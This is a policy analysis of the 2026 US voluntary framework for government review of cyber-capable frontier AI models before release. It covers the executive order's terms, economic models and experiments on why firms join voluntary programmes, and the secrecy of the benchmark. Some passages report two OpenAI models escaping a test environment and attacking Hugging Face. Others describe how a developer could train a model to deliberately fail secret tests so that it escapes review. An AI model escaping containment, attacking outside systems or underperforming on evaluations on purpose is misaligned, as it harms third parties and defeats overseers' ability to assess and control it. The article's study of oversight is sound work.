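# Can a voluntary AI security framework be effective? Participation, trust and the evidence

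## The US voluntary framework and what would count as success

The United States has a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models before release. President Donald Trump called for it on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. A company that has built a model with strong hacking abilities can choose to give federal agencies up to 30 days with it before other outside organisations get access. The agencies finished the framework by the start of August, but the administration has kept the text from the public.

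A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so a frontier model from two years ago is an ordinary one now. Only a few companies build them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The term is industry shorthand and has no settled legal meaning.

The worry behind the order is that AI models could help attackers find software vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that let an outsider read, change or control something the owner meant to protect. Almost all software contains them, and finding a serious one can take a skilled person weeks. A model that can read code, guess where it breaks and test the guess does similar work much faster, and its operator can run many copies at once. Defenders can use such a model to find flaws and patch (correct) them, but attackers can use it to find the same flaws and break in. Much therefore depends on who gets the model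 first and how long they have it before everyone else does.

Events in 2026 made this concrete. In the spring Anthropic's Mythos model demonstrated that it could carry out cyberattacks, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, helped lead the government's response, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. In July two OpenAI models got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days, as Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported. Then on December 2 three federal cyber offices disclosed that US developers had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The offices saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they expect criminals and foreign adversaries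 to acquire such capabilities too, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). ("SI" is super intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI since September.)

### What the order provides

Section 2(d) covers software flaws rather than model reviews. Trump gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks, hospitals and utilities. Companies' participation is again voluntary. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, advise on the clearinghouse. Its staff are to coordinate teams as they scan the same software, confirm suspected flaws and decide which to patch first. Such a body can also share threat intelligence,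 meaning information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they exploit, so that others can defend themselves.

Section 3 covers the review of models. Section 3(a) requires the agencies to build a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The order does not define the term further, so it depends on the director's judgment of whether a model has crossed a threshold that the public cannot see. Developers and researchers learn the assessments only "as appropriate". This is an opaque benchmark, a test whose tasks, scoring or pass mark are hidden from the developers whose models it measures. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*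 (2026), points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch an error.

Cyber capability is also the only property that counts under 3(a), so a model that is poor at hacking but good at helping someone design a pathogen would fall outside the definition.

Section 3(b) sets out what a developer may do, and there are three things:

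- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", under conditions that protect secrets and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose those trusted partners, meaning organisations that use the model before general release, for example to find and fix their own weaknesses.

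The order places the 30 days before trusted partners get access, though press accounts tend to place them immediately before public release. Public release comes later, at a time the order doesn't specify. The order sets 30 days as a maximum and gives no minimum, so a developer that handed over a model for two days would comply. The order doesn't require the developer to fix what testers find, and it gives the government no power to hold back a release. This matches early plans from the spring, when some officials wanted the government to have first access but no veto, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

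Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A contributor to the online law journal Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed one anyway, because that would require a statute and the order invokes none. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about what a court would uphold and the second is about what a government can get companies to do without going to court. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's analysis for clients, finds no penalty for staying out, but warns that companies that do so might find it harder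 to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners.

Under section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone could enforce in court against the government. A developer whose model leaked during the review could not sue under the order, though it might have other grounds. A hospital or a citizens' group also could not use the order to make the agencies carry out a review they had skipped.

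The order does not exempt open-weight models, although newspapers have reported an exemption. Developers of these models publish the weights, which are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it does. Anyone can then download the model, alter it and run it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The reports of an exemption come from people who heard or saw the unpublished framework. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two phrases. If that is right, the agencies added the closed-source condition, which was not in Trump's order. The condition may not last, since Mitchell reported that officials told companies they were considering including open-weight models.

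### From the cancelled signing to the unpublished text

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI czar David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm that compared the draft with the final text. The concern, as another Just Security article explains, was that the draft might slow American companies in their race with China. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some people in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order has 30. The only other notable change BGR found was the addition of the Commerce secretary to the chain of consultation. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to the vice president, concluded that Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger dispute, since Trump signed "practically the same document."

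Section 3 gave the agencies 60 days, which ran out on August 1. On August 3 a White House official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework, but Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 officials took a group of invited companies through the finished framework. The same day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so officials chose to withhold the details. The official defended this by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed a freedom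 of information request for the text.

The refusal very probably still holds in December 2026. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). No release has been reported since. In November the administration replaced Cairncross, who had implemented the order, with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and take control in January, with many promises of investigations, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Several bills in Congress would make testing before release compulsory, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's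 *United States*.

The framework is separate from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that six technology companies signed on September 29. The Accord is also voluntary, and it concerns the companies' own controls and outside audits, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains.

### Four measures of success

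The framework could "work" in at least four senses: it includes the right models (coverage), taking part delivers something (depth), it changes what companies do (additional effect), or it reduces the harm from attacks (outcome). A scheme can do well on one and badly on another.

**Coverage** depends on whether the riskiest models are included, so counting companies is a poor way to measure it. If nine developers out of ten take part and the tenth has the best hacking model, coverage is bad. For the same reason, it hardly matters if many companies with less advanced systems are left out, as Axios reports they probably will be. The reported exemption for open-weight models could matter a great deal, because the days before release are the last chance for anybody to act on those models. Coverage also has a gap in time, because a review tied to the release date does little about what a model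 does inside its own company months earlier. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began in a test environment, not with a customer.

**Depth** is what participation achieves. In shallow participation, a few officials get a login and a demonstration. In deep participation, skilled testers get enough time and versions of the model without its safety restrictions, the developer fixes what they find, and trusted partners patch their systems before anyone can use the model to attack them. The order is compatible with either, and the reported details point both ways. Axios' sources described high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses a model, which suggests serious access. They also said officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the released version. This lets testers examine the real product, but any flaw they find turns up late, when a delay hurts the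 developer most.

The depth of testing also depends on who does it. The government's best-known model-testing team is in the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes that the center began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice; until this autumn it was CAISI. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director, according to an Associated Press report in Independent en Español, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The order names CAISSI's parent institute only as a body to consult, so the NSA may do the deeper testing itself, but nobody outside can tell.

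**Additional effect** is the change in behaviour that the programme causes, beyond what its members would have done anyway. A scheme with excellent coverage can still have little or no additional effect. Suppose that six companies build every model that worries the NSA, and that five of them already let government scientists test their models before release. If all six join the framework, coverage is complete, but only one more company gets tested. If that company was about to agree to testing anyway, the additional effect is zero.

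On May 5, four weeks before the order, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. The companies were to give government scientists new models before public release so they could look for security flaws, according to a Reuters story in ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Leading developers had also promised the Biden White House in 2023 that they would test their systems before release. For companies with this history, joining the framework is weak evidence of changed behaviour. Any additional effect would have to come from deeper cooperation, such as the NSA's classified tests or the trusted partners' head start, neither of which was part of the May agreements' announced purpose.

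Comparing members with non-members does not solve the problem because of selection bias, the error that arises when those who join a programme already differ from those who stay out. For example, members might fix 90% of serious flaws before release and non-members 50%. If members were already fixing 85% before they joined, and nothing else changed in the meantime, the programme accounts for only 5 points of the 40-point gap, and the rest is selection bias.

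Companies' motives also make success harder to judge. A company may behave better because of the regulatory threat, meaning it expects a binding rule to follow if voluntary action fails. BGR reports that fears of a voluntary system later becoming mandatory persist in the industry. Strictly, good behaviour caused by that threat would have happened without the framework. But the effects of the threat and the framework are hard to separate, because a government that has built a working benchmark can more credibly threaten to make it compulsory. The Just Security article on the cancelled signing praises the benchmark for this reason, as scaffolding for a mandatory regime. Other companies may become free riders, which benefit from others' participation without taking part. A free rider skips the wait of up to 30 days but still runs its business on software that other companies' models helped to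 patch.

**Outcome** means fewer or less harmful attacks. It is what the public cares about, and it is the hardest of the four to observe. The number of attacks depends on criminals, foreign governments and models that no US agency sees, and better detection raises the recorded number. Isolating the framework's effect would require a comparison with a world that has the same AI models but no framework, which nobody can observe. Defensive work can also cause harm. Patches for vulnerabilities found by AI led to a string of outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies this autumn, according to the report in the Hindustan Times, so the number of patches shipped would be a misleading measure of harm avoided.

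Outcome can also differ from the other three. One powerful open-weight model from outside the framework could do more damage than a year of careful reviews prevents. A single early warning could also justify a scheme that few companies had joined. The December cryptography disclosures are a public example of early warning, in which developers reported their discoveries and assessed the danger together with the agencies. The agencies' statement, as The Paypers reported it, does not connect those disclosures to the framework.

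## Models and experiments on why firms join voluntary programmes

A developer that takes part in a voluntary review faces days of delay, gives up staff time and risks a secret leaking. With no penalty for staying out, it needs some other reason to join. Economists have studied such reasons since the 1990s, mostly for factories and farms that pollute. In their models, firms join because they fear a law, or because members get something that outsiders don't. They stay out when they can free-ride on the firms that join. Researchers who model races between AI developers have added the problem that a firm may join and then cheat.

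### The threat of a law

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator who offers polluters a voluntary agreement while a legislature might pass a law. For example, if a law would cost a firm $100m and has a 20% chance of passing, its expected cost is $20m, so the firm should accept any agreement that costs less than $20m and prevents the law. Both sides can gain, because a firm that chooses its own method can often reach the same result more cheaply than one following a rule. But the likelihood of a law limits what an agreement can achieve. If the chance is only 5%, the firm will accept a cost of at most $5m, and a regulator who asks for more will get no members.

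In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) modelled the threat of a stricter law as coming from consumers. Consumers would like such a law, but organising and lobbying for one is expensive, so they do it only if the law would improve matters enough to cover the expense. Firms can therefore clean up just enough that the remaining improvement isn't worth lobbying for. They also used data on toxic chemical releases, with membership in conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat, and found that firms cut their releases when the threat grew. The stand-in is imperfect, since conservation groups can also embarrass a company or win over its customers with no law involved.

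*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes reduced support for stricter regulation among voters, activists and government officials. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. This gives companies a reason to favour voluntary programmes. It is also a reason for others to be careful, because a framework that required little of AI developers could do more to prevent a binding testing law than to prevent attacks.

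Volunteering can also backfire on the firm. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2016) models regulators who decide how much to demand of each company. A company that does a lot voluntarily shows them that it can, so they may demand more of it than of its rivals if a law passes anyway. An AI developer might similarly worry that handing over a model for 30 days without much trouble would show Congress that 30 days is bearable.

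All of this assumes that the threat is real. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considered the opposite case, in which a government offers firms some technical help and good publicity because political opposition has ruled out anything stronger. If the US framework came about this way, its existence suggests that the threat was weak, and the theory predicts undemanding terms. The order's terms are undemanding, but that is also consistent with a cautious first step by a government that meant to go further.

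### Benefits that only members get

In economics, a club good is a benefit that only members share. A reputation can be one if customers prefer members and can identify them. Cavaliere (1999), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation*, modelled a monopolist whose customers care about the environmental quality of its products. If customers buy only once, the firm has no reason to spend money on quality they can't verify, so quality is low. If customers buy repeatedly, the firm may do better by building a reputation, which would explain why some companies do more than environmental standards require.

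The framework isn't well suited to showing buyers that a model has been seriously reviewed. A bank choosing between AI suppliers might pay more for a model that had passed a serious government review, but it can't tell a serious review from a token one while the framework's text stays unpublished.

Governments can offer members more tangible benefits. Innes and Sam (2008) contrast two programmes of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the older one, the agency promised "enforcement neutral" treatment, meaning that members got no relief from normal enforcement and non-members got no extra scrutiny. Under the later one, Performance Track, the agency let members report less often, gave them more flexible air permits and reviewed their water discharge permits faster. If Levi, Ridgway and colleagues are right, the nearest equivalents for AI developers are trusted-partner status and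 easier access to federal contracts.

### Free riding

The weakness of threatening a whole industry with a law is that if enough firms act, every firm avoids the law, including those that did nothing. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, use an example of two identical firms to show the consequences.

Each firm emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100. Cutting emissions costs it the square of the cut, so a cut of 2 units costs $4 and a cut of 4 units costs $16. The regulator wants total emissions down from 20 to 16 and will tax both firms at $4 a unit if they don't get there voluntarily. If both firms join, each cuts 2 units. If only one joins, it has to cut all 4 by itself. If neither joins, each cuts 2 units because of the tax and then pays $32 on the remaining 8. Their profits, with firm A's first, are:

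| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| **A stays out** | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If A expects B to join, A earns more by staying out ($100) than by joining ($96). If A expects B to stay out, A earns more by joining ($84) than by paying the tax ($64). So one firm joins, the industry meets the target, and the free rider earns more than the firm that joined. The theory can't predict which firm will be the free rider. With a harder target of 12 units, a firm that joined alone would earn $36, the same as under the tax, so it's also possible that neither firm joins.

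Dawson and Segerson get much the same result for an industry of any size. Some firms join and the rest free-ride, but the industry still meets the target. The programme survives, although the total cost of the cuts is higher than under a tax because a few firms do all the cutting.

That is fairly reassuring about pollution, but much less so about AI. One factory can cut emissions on another's behalf because the regulator only cares about the total, whereas reviewing one company's AI model does not make another company's model any safer. If five developers take part and Congress loses interest in a law, the sixth avoids both the review and the law, however dangerous its model is.

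### A worked example

An invented example shows how one developer might weigh these considerations. Joining would delay a release by ten days, at $5m a day, and create a 1% chance of a leak that would lose the firm $1bn, or $10m on average. The expected cost is therefore $60m. Joining would also earn the firm $30m from federal sales it would otherwise miss, and lower the chance of a binding law by enough to be worth $20m. The expected benefit is $50m, so the firm stays out.

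Now suppose the agencies need only five days. The cost falls to $35m, the benefits are still $50m, and the firm joins.

Then suppose that other developers have already joined, which has lowered the chance of a law. The firm gets the $20m whether it joins or not, so it is no longer a reason to join. Joining costs $35m and brings $30m, so the firm stays out again, although the review has not changed.

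The break-even delay is eight days if joining affects the chance of a law and four days if it doesn't. The firm would join in either case if agencies could finish in three days, but they might have to test less thoroughly to do so. Trust also affects the decision. With a five-day delay and joining still affecting the chance of a law, the firm would refuse if it thought the chance of a leak was 3% rather than 1%, because the cost would then be $55m. A firm that doesn't know what a secret test measures has to guess at several of these numbers.

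The experiments with voters, activists and officials suggest that one more member might make a political difference, contrary to another assumption of the free-riding argument. If demand for a law falls most when the whole industry has joined, the last holdout has more influence over the law than any firm that joined earlier. There are perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, so each could plausibly be the last holdout, which makes free riding somewhat less attractive than in an industry of hundreds of firms.

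### Protection from lawsuits as a reason to join

A government can avoid the free-rider problem by offering a benefit that outweighs the burden of joining and that only members can get. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes protection from lawsuits. Under US tort law, people who suffer injury or loss can sue whoever wrongfully caused it. Courts have not settled how far an AI developer is responsible when, for example, a customer uses its model to commit fraud.

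In Ball's scheme, a legislature sets up a commission that licenses private bodies to write safety and security standards for AI developers. A developer can choose to seek certification from one of these bodies, which then audits it every year. While the certificate lasts, nobody can sue the developer in tort for harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The developer loses this protection if it breaks the standards, or if its behaviour is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

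One danger is that every company picks the most lenient certifier. Ball answers that the commission can revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and all its clients then lose their protection at once. A careful company would therefore avoid sharing a certifier with careless ones.

If this protection is worth $15m to the firm in the worked example, the firm joins even after other developers have prevented the law, because joining brings $45m and costs $35m. Other companies' participation doesn't reduce the $15m, because each company is protected only by its own certificate. Ball also expects certification to help developers sell to corporate customers, especially in regulated industries, and thinks this may matter more to developers than an ordinary fine.

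Ball's proposal overlaps with the framework, since his list of things developers might do includes giving models to the government for national security testing before release. It is also broader, because Ball prefers to oversee companies rather than individual models, which could cover models that a company uses only internally. He would let companies be sued for harm they cause themselves, such as when a model escapes from an internal test and attacks someone, so a certificate wouldn't have shielded OpenAI from a claim by Hugging Face.

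The main objection is that victims of misuse would lose the defendant most able to pay. Ball replies that lawsuits serve victims badly, with roughly half of the compensation going to lawyers and administration. Ball also argues that nobody can sue the phone company because a fraudster used a telephone, but this comparison is weaker for a model that finds the vulnerability and writes the attack itself. The protection is also worth only as much as the lawsuits it prevents, so companies have little reason to seek a certificate if courts decide that developers owe little for their customers' misuse.

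Ball also offers softer versions. The protection could exclude incidents above a threshold, such as $500m of property damage, or courts could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim shows otherwise. He concedes that some companies might not join if they were offered only the presumption. All versions need a statute, so the agencies could not add any of them to the framework by themselves.

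### Pledges in an AI race

A voluntary programme achieves little if companies join and then ignore their commitments. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues modelled this problem in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) as a race between two developers for a large prize. In each round, a developer works either safely, which costs more, or unsafely, which makes it faster by a factor *s*. If the winner has worked unsafely in every round, a disaster wipes out all its gains with probability *r*.

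Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe developers also share it, but they reach it *s* times as fast and keep it only with probability 1 − *r*, where *r* is the risk of disaster. The pair therefore does better by being safe when *r* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer racing against a safe one takes the whole prize, so developers who copy whatever earns more settle on safety only if *r* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* at 1.5, the value in the simulations, developers are jointly better off being safe once the risk of disaster passes 33%, but they keep racing unsafely until it passes 78%.

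Han and colleagues then let developers pledge to work safely. A pledge takes effect only if both sides make it, and a developer that openly refuses can race unsafely without punishment. A developer that pledges and then works unsafely can be slowed down as a penalty, either by its rival, which also loses some speed, or by an outside institution.

In simulations with 100 players, the most successful strategy in the lower part of the range between 33% and 78% was to pledge, keep the pledge, punish cheats, and race unsafely against anyone who refused to pledge. This strategy discourages cheating through punishment and discourages refusal by exposing refusers to unsafe rivals. But when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as it slowed the cheat, some players who pledged and then raced unsafely could survive. A weaker penalty from the institution also led to less safety in that range.

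The order lacks both features. It doesn't punish members that take part only for show, and section 3 doesn't make one company's participation conditional on another's. Under this model, we would expect some members to join in name only.

An alternative is to punish every unsafe developer, whether or not it has made a pledge. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), the same four researchers found that this can slow risk-takers but can also suppress useful innovation. Rewarding safe developers avoided that drawback in several scenarios. The later model therefore does not punish developers that honestly refuse to pledge, because developers gain from moving fast when the risk of disaster is low.

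But the model includes only the developers' own losses. It leaves out, for example, the harm done when a hospital shuts down after a cyberattack. Counting such harm would make safety worthwhile at a lower risk of disaster and make leaving refusers alone look like a worse idea.

### Laboratory experiments

*Voluntary Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson and Wu, 2003) sets out a theory that the threat of a tax can lead polluters to meet a target voluntarily. Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2006) tested this theory in experiments at Cornell University, reported in *An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution*. The 138 participants played for small sums of money, and most had been in an economics experiment before.

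Participants played in groups of six, each as a firm that earned most by emitting 20 units. The group's target was 72 units instead of 120, or 12 each. If the group missed it, every member paid a tax on the group's total emissions above a threshold for the next three rounds. A lower threshold meant a heavier tax. In one version the threshold fell further the more the group had missed its target, which in theory rules out the outcome where nobody makes any effort. In another the participants could talk for up to five minutes every five rounds, but could not make threats or pay each other. Four groups played each version for 18 rounds:

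| Version | Average number of rounds in which a group met the target voluntarily | Groups that never met it |
|---|---|---|
| Light tax (threshold 66), no talking | 1.5 | 3 of 4 |
| Heavy tax (threshold 50), no talking | 5.75 | 2 of 4 |
| Tax that grew with the miss, no talking | 3.5 | 3 of 4 |
| Heavy tax (threshold 50), with talking | 17 | 0 of 4 |

The averages slightly overstate how badly the silent groups did, because each miss meant three rounds of tax, which left a group that always missed with only five attempts. Still, eight of the twelve silent groups never succeeded. The groups that talked failed only once in total, when a participant typed the wrong number.

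In the first round under threat, 58 of the 72 participants in the silent groups cut their emissions to 12 or below, and Suter and colleagues suspect that most of the others had miscalculated, so greed doesn't seem to explain the failures. But a group of six needs nearly everyone to cut enough. If each member does so with a probability of 80%, all six do so only about a quarter of the time. When participants learned that others weren't cutting, they gave up too. Under the light tax, average emissions in the voluntary rounds rose from 14.8 units in the first half of the game to 17.3 in the second.

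The threatened tax still worked when the voluntary stage failed. Suter and colleagues found that the versions without talking achieved 75% to 82% of the possible benefit to society, about the same as a plain tax from the start (82%), while the version with talking achieved 98%. In their later journal article, *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution*, Suter, Segerson and colleagues (2010) again concluded that the severity of the threatened tax and the chance to communicate were critical.

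In a newer experiment on an AI race, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of losing everything rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version.

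The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The interesting results come from analyses the researchers chose afterwards, so they deserve less confidence. Players chose Unsafe more often after their rival had done so. When the race was level and the player's own last choice had been Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

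The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, players were less likely to choose Unsafe the further ahead they were, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that none of these associations shows that one round's choice caused the next.

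The rival effect matters most for a voluntary framework because it suggests that one company skipping the review could lead others to skip it too. But players in this experiment could not make pledges. Han and colleagues cite older experiments in which commitments helped people cooperate, though not in an AI race. According to Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, the project behind the new experiment includes plans to test regulatory measures, such as safety agreements, on human participants.

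### From small stakes to very large firms

It's hard to say how much of this applies to a handful of companies worth many billions of dollars. Dawson and Segerson's model assumes identical firms, and participants in the Cornell experiment had identical payoffs. Frontier developers differ in what they sell, how much they depend on federal customers and how far ahead they are. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, by Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, examines how the pattern of connections between racers can change the outcome. But no model of this kind can predict what a particular company will do. Simulations with 100 players who imitate success describe what tends to spread through a population, and there are too few frontier developers to form one. If one large company refuses to join, perhaps because of a quarrel with the government or a single executive's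 opinion, coverage can collapse.

The stakes were also tiny. Participants at Cornell earned about $20 for an hour's play, and each unit of excess pollution cost each of them less than four cents in tax. Miscalculation may have been the main cause of failure, and a company with lawyers and economists on staff would be less likely to miscalculate. But a student decides alone and at once, while a company's sales, security and legal teams may want different things.

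It helps that the companies can easily talk to each other, since there are few of them and they know each other. But their discussions carry a legal risk that students don't face. Ball notes that developers who share safety information directly could break antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, and therefore need a go-between. The government could be one, and its August briefing at least gave the invited companies a chance to learn who else was interested.

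The biggest difference is probably the threat. At Cornell, the tax came in the round after every miss, and participants knew its rate in advance and could not lobby against it. A law on AI testing might take years or never pass, and AI companies can lobby over its terms. Three of them have already commented on a draft of the framework. Eight of twelve silent groups never met their target even under a certain and immediate penalty, so a distant and negotiable one is unlikely to do better unless the companies coordinate.

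## What a secret benchmark does to developers' willingness to take part

Participants in the Cornell experiment knew their group's target and what they would lose if they missed it. An AI developer deciding whether to join the framework doesn't know what score makes a model "covered" and, unless officials have explained it privately, doesn't know what the test measures either. That uncertainty is a drawback of joining. But a public test is easier to cheat on, so the government has to decide which parts to keep secret.

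### What a government can hide

Most exams are partly secret. A learner driver knows the rules of the road, roughly what counts as a fail and how to complain about an unfair examiner, but not the route. A government that tests AI models can make a separate choice about each of these:

- the tasks, such as a piece of software that the model has to break into;
- the scoring, including how many attempts the model gets and whether a partial break-in counts;
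- the threshold above which a model is covered;
- the assessors who run the test;
- the results;
- the route for contesting a decision.

In the US framework, the tasks, scoring and threshold are secret. Officials share results at their discretion, and the order provides no way to contest them.

On August 5, the day after officials briefed the invited companies, De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposed a way to judge such a scheme. She accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, and that some technical detail should stay secret. Her test is whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions:

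1. **What makes a model covered?** The public knows only that the test concerns advanced cyber capabilities. De Mooy wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that count, the standard of evidence and the way the NSA director decides.
2. **How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?** The order sets the 30-day maximum, but De Mooy points out that nobody has defined when the clock starts, what justifies an extension or what follows at the end. She wants release to be the default unless the government cites a legal power to prevent it.
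3. **Who gets early access, and by what criteria?** About 100 organisations had access when she wrote, with no published criteria.
4. **What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?** The order offers nothing. De Mooy wants a written explanation and an appeal to a different authority.
5. **What will the public learn, and when?** Neither the administration nor the companies have to release results or even say who took part, as CBS News reported. De Mooy wants at least yearly figures on how many models the agencies reviewed, how long they took and what they decided.

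The companies that have seen the unpublished framework may have found answers to some of these questions in it. Those answers would help them plan, but would not help customers, Congress or a developer outside the group.

### Arguments for secrecy

The argument for hiding the tasks is strong, and some critics of the framework accept it. In *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) objects to the secret threshold but expects developers to game a benchmark almost immediately if they can see its prompts, attack methods or detailed scoring rules.

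A developer that wants to avoid a 30-day review wants a low score. If it had the tasks, it could train its model to fail them while leaving it able to do similar things elsewhere. On most tests, developers want high scores, and a model that has trained on the questions scores higher than it deserves. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, gives this as the reason for governments to have their own tests. If published tasks got into a model's training data by accident, the model might score too high on the government's benchmark as well, and the government might designate it for no good reason.

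A benchmark's developer can keep the tasks secret and still publish other details. Scale's new chemistry benchmark, DualChem, which it developed with CAISSI, has 600 questions about substances and processes that have both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale is withholding the test data, but it has announced what the questions cover, who wrote and reviewed them, and the results for about 30 frontier models (generally about 50% accuracy, with the best at around 67%). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISSI's parent institute, also started a programme in July that evaluates models on data withheld from developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

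The argument for hiding the threshold and the results is that adversaries could use them. A foreign government could learn from a published threshold how much hacking ability worries the United States, and thieves could learn from a list of covered models which ones to steal. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start on offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

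These arguments seem weaker when applied to the threshold. "62 out of 100" means little to somebody who has never seen the test, and a foreign government can measure a released model for itself. A plain description, such as "can break into a well-defended company network without human help", would reveal more, but adversaries presumably already know that such a model is dangerous. The Semafor column also suggests that there may not be much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe. If that's true, secrecy mostly hides how immature the tests are, and immature tests need outside criticism more than mature ones do.

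### Arguments against secrecy

A developer can't plan a release without knowing whether the model is covered. It has to promise customers a date, reserve computing capacity and coordinate with partners, possibly months ahead. Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. A cautious company would allow the 30 days for every model that might be covered, including some that turn out not to be.

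De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will want to review the model. One way to allow this is to announce a computing threshold in advance. An earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. But she warns that such a threshold is only a rough screen. A developer can stay just under it, better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing, and cheap additional training can change what a finished model does. She would use the threshold to decide which models need a closer look, and use proper tests to judge whether they are dangerous.

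Secrecy also prevents developers from checking whether they are treated alike. Mingyan Liu notes in a memo for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) that developers can't examine the tests or verify that the agencies apply them consistently, because the agencies do the checking internally. Suppose two rivals release similar models and the NSA director designates only one. There might be a sound technical reason, but the designated company can't tell this from favouritism, and it could lose customers to its rival while it waits.

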